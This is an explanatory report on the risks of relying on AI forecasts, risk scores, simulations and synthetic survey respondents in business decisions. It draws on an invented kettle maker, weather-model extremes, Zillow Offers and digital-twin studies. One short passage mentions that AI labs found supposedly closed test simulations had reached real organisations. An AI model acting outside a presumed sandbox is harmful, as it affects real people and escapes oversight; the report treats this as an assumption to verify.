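# Risks of relying on AI simulations and monitoring signals in organisational decisions

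## How firms use AI for sensing and simulation

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor their markets, suppliers, plants and products, and increasingly to estimate the effects of a decision before they make it. *Sensing* is collecting and filtering information about a firm's surroundings and operations. *Scenario simulation* is running a model to estimate what would follow from a decision, or from an outside event such as a port closure. Before AI, buyers read the trade press and phoned their suppliers, and planners used spreadsheets long before they had machine learning, the family of methods in which software fits its own rules to past data. Software now does much of the reading and estimating. A manager may learn of a supplier's troubles only from a score on a screen, and of customers' likely reaction only from a number produced by a simulation, with little else to check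 either against.

### One decision in five steps

Tarn, an invented firm, makes electric kettles. It sells 100,000 a year at €40 each, and each costs €30 to make. Its thermostats come from a supplier called Brill, which has started delivering late. Using another supplier would add €2 to the cost of each kettle, and Tarn would pass that on by raising its price to €42. Tarn has to decide whether to drop Brill and raise the price.

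The work starts with data, which includes Tarn's own delivery records, invoices and sales figures, as well as news reports, company accounts and competitors' prices. A purchasing manager used to gather what she could by hand, for a few important suppliers, a few times a year. Software now collects it continuously, and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) sort and summarise the written part. According to Roland Berger's *The AI-infused Supplier Risk Radar* (2026), a consultancy article, most organisations still depend on periodic financial reviews and manual monitoring, and so find a problem only after it has happened.

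Next, Tarn's system turns the data into a *monitoring signal*, which is a score, alert, dashboard figure or test result that a firm uses to judge how something is going. The system combines the late deliveries, some unpaid bills and a news item about layoffs into a single figure, a 20% chance that Brill stops delivering within the year. The purchasing manager used to make that judgement herself, from phone calls and years of dealing with Brill's staff, and she would seldom have put a number on it. Tarn cannot measure Brill's health directly, so the system relies on late deliveries and unpaid bills instead. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that, like these, stands in for the thing one cares about, and most monitoring signals rest on at least one.

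Tarn then simulates both choices. Suppose that a failure at Brill would stop production for three months. Tarn would lose 25,000 sales at a margin of €10, or €250,000. If it stays with Brill, its expected profit for the year is €1,000,000 less 20% of €250,000, or €950,000. If it switches, the margin remains €10, but the higher price will put off some customers. To estimate how many, Tarn prompts a language model to answer as several hundred different kettle buyers would, and 3% of these *synthetic respondents* decline to buy. A later section discusses how well such answers match those of real customers. Switching then yields €970,000, which is €20,000 more than staying. In the past, the sales director would have guessed the lost sales from the last price rise or paid for a survey, and someone in finance would have entered the figure in a spreadsheet.

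The decision depends on *p*, the chance that Brill fails, and *d*, the share of customers lost. A failure costs a quarter of a year's profit, so switching pays only if *d* is smaller than *p*/4. If *p* is 20%, *d* must be below 5%. If 7% of real buyers leave instead of the simulated 3%, switching makes Tarn €20,000 worse off, even though the screen would have looked the same on the day of the decision.

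When a firm makes a decision, the software ranks the options or recommends one, and a manager accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Without such software, people mostly decide through discussion. For *SCSimulator*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed three senior managers from manufacturing firms about how they choose supply-chain partners. The managers described small leadership groups deciding in meetings, and worried about how much those decisions depended on individual experience. One admitted that a firm signing a contract may assume the other side sees things the same way and completely misjudge its priorities. Human judgement is therefore an imperfect benchmark for the software.

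The last step is feedback. Tarn's database records the sales at €42, the forecasting software refits itself to them, and the next decision starts from the updated model. Previously, a person did this in a yearly review, or no one did it. The record can mislead, though. If Brill later fails, the risk score will look correct even if losing Tarn's orders caused the failure.

### Four ways of producing an answer

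"AI" in the Tarn story refers to several kinds of software. Each is prone to different errors, so it matters which one a number came from.

*Anomaly detectors and risk scores* produce warnings. A detector learns the usual range of a measurement and raises an alert when a new reading falls too far outside it. A risk score combines several indicators into one number, typically weighting each by how closely it tracked past trouble. General Motors has run a suite of supplier-monitoring tools since 2022. *How AI is revolutionizing GM's supply chain* (Morrison, 2025) describes one that classifies and tags thousands of public posts a day for signs of trouble such as natural disasters, another that monitors thousands of sites and flags high-risk situations, and a third that alerts the staff who can act. Morrison, GM's head of purchasing, says in Tech Brew's *How GM is using AI to keep supply chains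 intact* (2025) that before the pandemic the company knew its direct suppliers well but knew much less about the smaller firms behind them. Many of those deeper relationships are confidential, so GM's map of them still depends on what suppliers agree to disclose. GM credits the system with helping it avoid plant stoppages when China restricted rare earth exports. Both accounts rely on GM's own people, and neither reports how many false alarms the tools raised or how many disruptions they missed.

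*Statistical forecasts* extend patterns in past data to a future date. One Amazon model predicts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. Earlier systems used sales history, and the new one also uses data such as weather patterns and holiday schedules, so that sunscreen reaches Cape Cod in time for summer. The company claims a 10% improvement in long-term national forecasts for sales events and a 20% improvement in regional forecasts for millions of popular items. It does not define "improvement", so outsiders can't tell how large the remaining errors are.

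In *simulators with explicit rules*, people write down how the parts of a system work (this conveyor moves so many pallets a minute, that machine stops for cleaning every eight hours) and the computer works out what follows. PepsiCo uses one to test changes to some US plants and warehouses on a digital twin, a software copy of a physical site. Siemens, which supplies the software, reports a 20% rise in throughput at the first deployment and says that AI agents testing changes on the copy find up to 90% of potential issues before anyone moves a machine. Packaging World's *PepsiCo Pilots Digital Twins to Trial Plant Changes* also reports a cut in capital spending of up to 15%. A firm can measure throughput on the factory floor, but the 90% figure is harder to interpret because calculating it requires a full count of potential issues, including those nobody found.

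Amazon combined optimisation, machine learning and simulation to reorganise its US delivery network into regions. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says the new strategy helped cut the cost of serving customers by $0.45 an item in 2023.

*Language models that play a part* work without such rules. The user describes a person or a company in a prompt, and the model produces what a person or company of that description might plausibly reply. Andrea Berki-Nnuji of the advertising agency Crowley Webb described a pricing case in an interview for Digiday's *Why agencies are taking a hybrid approach to synthetic audience research*. A client about to open a business did not know what people would pay or whether they would want a membership. The agency built personas for families, single people and various interests, and asked them. Berki-Nnuji said, before the business had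 opened, that the agency was "able to get the price right".

A model can simulate a supplier or a rival in the same way. Gao and colleagues built a research prototype in which language models act as firms in a supply chain, choosing and dropping partners and adapting as conditions change. A manager watches the network shift and can alter the settings. The researchers call it an exploratory tool to use alongside rigorous analysis, and write that such systems cannot yet give definitive or fully reliable answers.

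### How many firms do this

The US Census Bureau tracks AI use through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. In November 2025 it added questions about AI use in 15 business functions, from finance to research (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues estimate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one function between November and January. The figure rises to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms are more likely to use AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%, so the estimates could be biased if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms.

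The share has probably grown since. TechInformed, citing a July paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts it at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so part of any increase after that date may come from the new wording.

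For sensing and simulation, the breakdown of AI use by business function matters more than the total. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing and 45% in strategy and business development, while sourcing, production and distribution come last. Tarn's simulated customers therefore fall in a more common area of business AI use than its supplier score. The 45% amounts to roughly 8% of all firms. This is a rough upper limit on the share using AI to make strategic decisions, because it also includes firms that only use a chatbot to edit strategy memos. Where workers use generative AI, the most common task by far is writing or editing.

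*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In this survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June, nearly nine in ten said that their organisations regularly use AI in at least one function. The Census Bureau counts businesses, including very small ones, whereas McKinsey counts respondents, more than a third of whom work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Use is also often shallow. Only 5% of the McKinsey respondents reported scaling up AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own) in supply chain and inventory management.

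### Why firms delegate

Managers most readily cite speed as their reason for using AI. When tension rose around the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for plastic resins, Heather Kinzel, who directs purchasing at the moulded plastic parts maker Kaysun, needed to find other places to buy. In Insight on Business' *AI transforms procurement from back office task to strategic front line*, she recounts using AI to build a detailed risk assessment, with potential alternative suppliers, in six hours instead of about two weeks. She adds that a user still has to know what to look for and check the facts, which is harder with less time.

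Cost also encourages firms to use AI, above all in market research, where recruiting and paying real people takes up much of the budget. Qualtrics' *AI to Drive Massive Changes to Market Research in 2025* lists limited budgets, privacy concerns, scarce data and survey fatigue as the problems that synthetic respondents will ease. Qualtrics sells research software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting these problems. Buyers seem warier. Crowley Webb's clients all choose a mixture of synthetic and human respondents, and Berki-Nnuji told Digiday that she would struggle to sell a fully synthetic study.

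Firms also use AI for coverage that no budget for human labour could fully replace. GM has more than 18,000 suppliers, with further layers of firms behind them. It could not pay enough analysts to read everything published about all of them every day, so most of those suppliers would go unmonitored without software.

A firm also has questions that it cannot put to real people, or cannot ask without changing the answer. Tarn can hardly ask Brill how it would respond to losing the contract. A shop that hasn't opened has no customers to survey, and firms don't rebuild a warehouse three times to compare layouts. Simulation is most attractive in these cases, but they are also the ones where a firm has the least real evidence to check it against.

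### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Heavy use of AI is not necessarily a mistake. *Over-reliance* means following a system's output when doing so makes the decision worse. It happens when people trust a system more than its reliability on the question at hand justifies. Suppose Tarn's risk score is right about nine suppliers in ten, and the purchasing manager, judging alone, is right about seven in ten. If she can't tell which cases the score gets wrong, she does best to follow it every time, and overruling it on a hunch will cost Tarn money. But for suppliers in a country where the software has little data, the score may be right only half the time. If she is still right about seven in ten there but keeps following the score, she is over-relying on it, even though her behaviour hasn't changed.

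Reliance on AI can go wrong in this way through three failures, which later sections discuss. First, a simulation can leave out a risk. If Brill and its replacement both buy their metal from one plant, and Tarn's model doesn't include that plant, Tarn will pay €2 a kettle for protection it does not get. Second, managers can trust a score more than its record warrants, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output with too little checking. Third, a measure can lose its meaning once people work to improve it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. For example, if Tarn ranks its suppliers by on-time delivery, they can climb the ranking by promising later dates.

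## How simulations leave risks out

A simulation can mislead Tarn if it contains a wrong number, connects its parts incorrectly, or leaves out something that matters. Each fault needs a different fix. People who doubt a simulation most often run it more times, which fixes none of these faults.

### Three gaps

A model with a *wrong parameter* has the right structure but a wrong number. If the real chance that Brill fails is 10%, not the 20% on Tarn's screen, staying with Brill is worth €975,000 a year and switching is worth €970,000, so Tarn should keep its supplier. The errors of simulated customers, which the next section covers, mostly cause harm this way, by giving Tarn the wrong figure for how many buyers a price rise will drive away. This gap is the easiest to work on because a planner can rerun the model at 10%, 20% and 30% and see where the decision changes, though she still has to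 choose the range.

A model has a *wrong mechanism* when it contains the right quantities but links them incorrectly. In Tarn's simulation, a three-month stoppage loses three months of sales, and then sales return to normal. But retailers may give the empty shelf space to a rival. If that raises the cost of a failure from three months' profit to six, staying is worth only €900,000. Tarn could enter a bigger loss, but the simulation would then overstate the cost of a one-week stoppage, which no retailer would punish, because the rule that converts weeks into lost sales would still be wrong.

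A *missing variable* is harder to find. Suppose half of Brill's 20% risk of failure comes from the possible closure of the metal plant it shares with its replacement. Staying with Brill is still worth €950,000, but switching now carries a 10% chance of losing a quarter of Tarn's €970,000. That makes switching worth €945,750, so the recommendation to switch was wrong. Nobody could have discovered this by adjusting the failure rate or the share of lost customers, because in Tarn's model the new supplier never fails. The shared plant is an *unmodelled risk*, a possible cause of loss for which the model has no variable, data or mechanism.

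### Why more runs do not help

Many simulations work by repetition. The computer plays out the year, drawing random numbers to decide whether Brill fails, and then does so again thousands of times and counts the failures. The error in the final figure has two parts:

(simulated frequency − model's probability) + (model's probability − real probability)

Only the first part depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs of a model in which Brill fails 20% of the time, the share of runs in which it fails will usually be between 12% and 28%, and with a million runs, between 19.9% and 20.1%. If the real chance is 30%, the million runs give a very precise but wrong estimate. This is arguably worse than the rough estimate, because a manager who sees "12% to 28%" at least knows to be careful.

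Running more simulations can help capture rare events that the model is already able to produce. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google weather model that can generate 1,000 simulations of the next two weeks, compared with the conventional 50 or so, and reports that the larger sets capture rare events better. If an event has a 1% chance of appearing in each run, 50 runs will miss it entirely about 60% of the time, while 1,000 runs will almost never miss it. But if the model gives the event no chance, no number of runs will produce it.

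### A thousand quiet days

Suppose Tarn has records for 1,000 working days, about four years, with no crisis in any of them. How often might crises happen?

Zero is a poor estimate of the crisis rate after four quiet years, because firms that have occasional crises often go that long without one. A more useful figure is the highest daily rate at which 1,000 quiet working days in a row would still be plausible. If *p* is the chance of a crisis on any one day, and the days are independent, the chance of 1,000 quiet days is (1 − *p*)^1000. This equals 5% when *p* is almost exactly 3/1,000. The result is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event. At 3/1,000 a day, a firm would average 0.75 crises over a 250-day year and have a slightly more than even chance of at least one.

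This is only an upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 quiet days are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one crisis in ten years, Tarn would need 7,500 quiet days, or 30 years of them. The rule also sets the bound too low, because it assumes that the days are independent and the underlying rate is constant. Credit was cheap and ports were open throughout the four years, so the record is closer to one long observation than to 1,000 separate ones.

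Tarn's analyst then builds a simulator that draws days at random from the record and strings them together into artificial years. She runs it for a million days. No crisis can appear, because every simulated day is a copy of one of the original 1,000. If she applies the rule of three to the simulated days, she gets an upper bound of 3 in a million, or about one crisis in 1,300 years. This bound is a thousand times smaller than the one from the original record, but she has learned nothing new about the world, because the simulator uses only the old records and a random number generator, and neither contains any information about the missing event.

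A more sophisticated simulator would fit a curve to the 1,000 days and draw simulated days from it, some of which can be worse than any on record. How often such days appear depends heavily on the curve. Under a bell curve, a fall of at least five standard deviations happens about once in 3.5 million days. Under a common alternative with fatter tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same spread), it happens about once in 620 days. The records can help the analyst choose between these two curves, since they also differ on ordinary days, but her estimates for falls beyond the worst on record still rely on the shape she picked.

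People make the same error without any software. In the opinion article *AI feels like an unstoppable force*, Bhardwaj and Sergeeva worry that AI will strengthen what management scholars call the confidence trap, the belief that a course of action is safe because it has worked so far. For example, an airline that has lengthened the gaps between maintenance checks without causing failures may be tempted to lengthen them again. They point to Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific after a decision to delay maintenance of a critical part, killing all 88 people aboard, though they say only that past success "perhaps" influenced the decision. By the rule of three, a clean record at one maintenance interval bounds the failure rate only at that interval, not at a longer one.

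### An AI weather model without strong storms

Business simulations are hard to test on crises that have never happened. Weather researchers can approximate such a test by deleting the worst events from a model's training data and checking whether the model forecasts them anyway.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI model can learn how storms work from weaker ones and apply that to stronger ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The model tested, FourCastNet, learns from past weather and contains no physics equations.

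The team began with a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Lower pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm, so they deleted every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. For a control version, they deleted a quarter of the data at random but kept all the strong storms, to separate the effect of missing storms from the effect of having less data. They removed strong storms only in the Western Pacific for a third version and only in the North Atlantic for a fourth, and left a fifth complete. The team trained five models on each dataset and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They ran each model with slightly varied starting conditions, which produced 5,100 forecasts per dataset for each phase of the storms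 at which forecasts began.

The full and control versions did fairly well, although they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed badly. Its forecasts barely dropped below 980 hPa, while the real storms all went below 970. A few runs reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. When the researchers started this version from a storm more intense than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong.

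The other results are more relevant to how firms buy software. The version without strong storms scored about as well as the others on ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A customer comparing the models by average accuracy could not have told which one was unable to produce a Category 5 hurricane.

Some knowledge did carry over between regions. The versions trained without strong tropical cyclones from just one ocean still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. In three of the 13 Western Pacific cases, the version trained without that ocean's strong cyclones matched the one trained on all the data. The training data also still included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help because they are driven by a different mechanism. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and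 cold air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour.

This is only an analogy, but if the same holds outside weather, a supplier-risk model could learn about a kind of supplier bankruptcy that Tarn has never experienced from the records of firms that have. Those firms' suppliers would have to fail for the same kinds of reasons as Tarn's.

### What the 2026 studies add

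The cyclone experiment covered only one type of weather and one fairly old model. The researchers expected the same limits to apply to newer models, but the experiment did not show this. Several later studies are relevant to this question.

In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, according to the weather reconstruction that the AI models learn from. The most in their training data for that area was 33 millimetres, yet two leading models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which had brought as much rain or more, rather than extrapolating beyond their training data. To check, the team capped the rainfall of those other storms at 30 millimetres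 in the training data and trained GraphCast further on the altered version. Its Dubai forecast fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still got the winds and pressure pattern right. This is the best evidence yet that the result from the cyclone study extends to a newer model. Even having a similar extreme event in the training data may not be enough. For five storms that brought around 90 millimetres, GraphCast forecast between 30 and 60, although its training data included a similar storm with 126.

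Researchers disagree about how AI compares with conventional weather models, which calculate the atmosphere's behaviour from physical equations. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on about 249,000 local heat, cold and wind records from 2020. The leading physics-based model beat every AI model at almost every forecast length. The AI forecasts were too mild, and the further a record exceeded the old one, the larger the error.

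Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, consider that comparison unfair. The AI models in it each give a single forecast and are trained to stay close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is always milder than the hottest of them. When they compared whole sets of forecasts for 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based set, while 9% to 17% exceeded every forecast in the set from Google's WeatherNext2.

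This is a strong reply, and it rules out any simple claim that AI models can't forecast records. But the gap on that measure is less impressive than it looks, because a standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based misses to between 9% and 16%, although the AI models stayed ahead on the study's main accuracy scores. Against readings from individual weather stations, about half of the records still exceeded every AI forecast, and just over 60% exceeded every physics-based forecast. The study covers one year and one variable, and its authors say it does not rule out limits on extrapolation. A record for London may also be ordinary weather in Madrid, so a model can forecast it by drawing on data from other places, as GraphCast did for Dubai.

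Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model they tested located cyclones better than the physics-based set for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated their peak winds. The Google model that Alet and colleagues describe largely overcomes this problem, and outperforms a specialised US hurricane model on intensity. The improvement came from adding a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, with wind measurements that the coarse weather data had blurred out. The extra runs were in addition to this new information. However, the database includes many Category 5 storms, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of storm that the database lacks.

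Simulations can also help people look for events that have not happened yet. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a computer to search for small changes to its starting conditions that would have turned it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The altered storm followed a track like Sandy's with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Firms do something similar in reverse stress testing (covered in a later section), where they start from a ruinous outcome and work back to possible causes. This kind of search finds new combinations of things already in the model, so it would not have found Tarn's metal plant.

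### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, also bought, renovated and resold homes through a service called Zillow Offers. Fortune (2021) quotes its chief executive, Rich Barton, as saying that the business depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. The margin for error was small. According to WRAL TechWire, the company aimed to stay within two percentage points of its goal, or $8,000 on a $400,000 home.

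On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites a report that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for about $2.8 billion.

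Zillow at first blamed a shortage of labour. Barton then said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected, citing a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and an unprecedented rise in prices. On the Zillow earnings call, he said that the company had tested its forecasts with historical data and countless simulations, but that prices had then differed from those forecasts, in both directions, "by much more than we modeled as possible".

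Zillow's simulations drew on a history that did not include a pandemic housing market, so running a huge number of them could not account for one. A company explaining a large loss has a reason to stress how extraordinary events were, but Zillow was not the only one whose models failed. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, as saying that "COVID broke our models", referring to economists and analysts generally.

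It is less clear which gap caused the loss. The model may have had the right structure but too low a figure for how much prices swing, or it may have misrepresented how offers turn into purchases. Anyone who makes offers on thousands of homes will price some too high and some too low, and owners are more likely to accept the high ones. Pricing errors that cancel out in a simulation therefore don't cancel out across the homes the firm buys. The write-down figure alone can't show how much of the loss arose this way.

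The size of Zillow's $304 million loss also depended on how many homes it chose to buy based on the forecast. Its revenue from selling homes grew from $186 million in the third quarter of 2020 to $1.17 billion a year later. The same percentage error on a business one-sixth the size would have cost about one-sixth as much. A firm that suspects its model leaves out a risk can't calculate the size of that risk, but it can limit how much it bets on the model being complete.

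### Where the simulation stops

Every simulation leaves something out, and someone has to decide what. Tarn's model stops at its direct suppliers, so it leaves out the metal plant. Zillow's model drew on past housing markets. In both cases, the people using the model assumed that nothing outside it would be important.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when actions inside the simulation have effects outside it. If Tarn tests new purchasing software on a copy of its ordering system that staff wrongly believe is disconnected, Brill will receive real orders. In 2026, AI laboratories including Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that tests they had believed were closed simulations had reached real organisations. Builders who label a system a "simulation" believe it is cut off from the real world, and they can check that belief like any other assumption.

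### Whether people do better

Human planners also miss unprecedented events. Wolf's remark was about human economists, and people decided when to service the Alaska Airlines jet. A purchasing manager who has never heard of the metal plant will leave it out of her reasoning, as Tarn's software did. If people are no better than simulations at anticipating such events, the gaps above are a reason for caution about forecasting in general rather than about AI in particular.

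Little evidence settles the matter. The weather comparisons above mostly test AI models against physics-based ones, not against unaided people. Human forecasters use both kinds of model. Alet and colleagues present their model as guidance for these forecasters, who commonly average several models, and found that adding it to a weighted average made the average substantially more accurate. This is a good reason to use the model alongside others, but it doesn't show what the forecasters would have missed without it.

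It would be very hard to test directly in business whether planners or simulations foresee more unprecedented events. Suppose planners foresee 10% of them and simulations foresee 20%. A researcher would need roughly 200 such events for each group, with every forecast recorded beforehand, to have a good chance of detecting even that twofold difference. Most firms face only a handful in a generation, and the events differ so much that combining them across firms would be questionable.

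Even without such a trial, we can compare how each might come to include a missing risk. A purchasing manager on the phone to the new thermostat maker may happen to ask where it buys its metal, and she can change her mind when she hears the answer. Tarn's simulation has no step that would raise that question, so the plant will stay out of it until a person adds it. The manager may well forget to ask, but if Tarn adopted the simulation partly to save her the phone call, Tarn has also lost one of its few chances to learn about the plant.

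## How well AI-simulated customers match real ones

Tarn's plan to switch suppliers relies on a simulation in which 3% of customers declined to pay €42. The switch would be a mistake if more than 5% of real customers declined. Several research teams have asked simulated and real people the same questions, and their results give some idea of how far Tarn can trust the 3% figure.

### How to build a simulated customer

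To make one synthetic respondent, Tarn gives the model a few lines describing a person, such as a 58-year-old woman in Lyon on a tight budget, along with a picture of the kettle and its price. It asks the model how likely she is to buy the kettle and saves the reply. Tarn repeats this with descriptions that match the ages and incomes of its real customers, then averages the results. The model relies on what people of that description tend to write and what others write about them, without information about any particular woman in Lyon. It also picks its words partly at random, so asking twice can produce different answers.

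In this section, a digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's data and meant to answer as that person would. (PepsiCo's digital twins are copies of buildings.) For one public dataset, Twin-2K-500, more than 2,000 Americans each spent almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions. Of these, 279 measure personality and 85 measure cognitive ability, while the rest cover demographics, economic preferences, common biases and reactions to prices. To query a twin, a researcher pastes all of that person's answers, roughly 128,000 characters, into a language model's prompt and adds a new questionnaire. The same model fills in the questionnaire for every twin, and software checks that no answer is missing or off the scale.

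### Nineteen studies of twins and their humans

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of such twins, which was led from Columbia University. The team invited people from the dataset back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods and privacy to hiring algorithms, and the team registered every study before collecting data. Each twin then answered the same new questions as its human.

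The team measured accuracy by dividing the gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between humans and twins on each outcome, which shows whether people who scored high had twins that also scored high.

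| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500+ answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The simulations had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The model achieved nearly nine-tenths of this improvement without any information about the person. Adding everything the person had disclosed in two and a half hours raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

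The full twins had a higher correlation, but at 0.197 it was still low. If both sets of answers follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the twins' answers rank two randomly chosen people in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For 0.197 that is 56%, compared with 50% by chance.

The extra data improved the ordering but not the accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic persona answers 3 for both, missing each by one point. The full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each by one point.

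Peng and colleagues discuss an earlier study that built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported much higher correlations. That study compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions, so a twin could do well by agreeing with the statements most people agree with. A firm usually wants to know who will buy a given product, so it needs to know how well the twins match differences between people on the same question.

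The twins' average answers also differed significantly from the human averages in 105 of the 164 outcomes, even after a strict correction for running so many tests.

Later models might do better, but there is probably a limit. The main results come from GPT-4.1, but the team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, up to Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. The team also trained a conventional machine-learning program on up to 650 people's real answers to each question, along with their full profiles, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers seem to contain only a little of what makes people respond differently, which would limit any language model that relies on them. The same comparison is also the study's best evidence in favour of the twins, because the conventional program needed about 180 people's real answers to a question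 to match the correlation the twins reached without any.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the errors into five kinds, which they found by exploring the data rather than testing predictions made in advance. The first is *insufficient individuation*, meaning the twins are too alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 17.5% of the scale from the answer the model gave with no personal information, and by 25.2% from the answer of the person it was meant to copy.

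The twins were even closer, at 13.2%, to personas given only the demographic facts. The researchers call this *stereotyping*, meaning that when a twin's answer differs from the generic one, it mostly moves towards what the model predicts for someone of that age, income and politics.

*Representation bias* means the errors are larger for some groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Tarn's simulation may therefore be least accurate for the customers most likely to object to an extra €2.

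The twins also showed *ideological biases*. Their answers expressed more trust in other people and more comfort with technology than the answers of the people they simulated. For example, their answers were more favourable to algorithms in hiring and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A company could easily mistake such answers for public support for its new app.

The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, while real people did not. They also failed to reproduce two habits that retailers rely on when they set out a price list. In the attraction effect, adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular, and in the compromise effect, shoppers drift towards the middle option. The twins did show a strong tendency to stick with a preselected option in a famous version of that experiment, but none in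 a newly designed version. They had probably absorbed the famous result from published research. A vendor who demonstrates a product by replicating well-known experiments may therefore be showing only that the product has absorbed their published results.

### Why more twins do not help

On average, the mean answer of the twins was 0.352 standard deviations away from the mean answer of the humans. To see what that costs a firm, compare it with the error from asking a small sample of real people. For any estimate of an average,

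mean squared error = bias² + variance/*n*

where *n* is the number of respondents and bias is the error that would remain however many there were. Let σ be the standard deviation of real people's answers. A random sample of people has no bias, so its mean squared error is σ²/*n*. A very large twin panel has almost no variance left in its average, but it keeps a squared bias of (0.352σ)², or 0.124σ². The two are equal when *n* is 1/0.124, which is about eight. Peng and colleagues round this to ten people.

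The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in standard deviations, assuming for simplicity that twins' answers vary as much as people's.

| Respondents | Real people | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Eight is, if anything, too high, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so the average squared error across the 164 outcomes must be at least 0.124σ². The gap also differs from question to question. A twin panel with a gap of 0.1σ is worth 100 people, while one with a gap of 0.7σ is worth two, and a firm can't tell which it has without asking some real people.

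Suppose 7% of Tarn's customers would leave. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is then √(0.07 × 0.93), or about 0.255, so a gap of 0.352 standard deviations is about nine percentage points. The simulation could plausibly show 16% leaving, or nobody. Tarn's decision changes at 5%, so the simulation is too imprecise to settle it. The mega-study's questions covered other subjects and mostly used rating scales. Answers about kettles may be easier to simulate, but Tarn has no evidence that they are.

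The same bias does less harm when a firm is only comparing options, because a simulation can give poor absolute figures and still rank products well. If simulated customers rate every kettle half a point too high, the better kettle still gets the higher rating.

### Colgate's 57 surveys

The most encouraging evidence is about ranking. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated how likely they were to buy new personal care products, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers work at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive. For each real respondent, they prompted a model with the person's available demographic details and showed it the same product.

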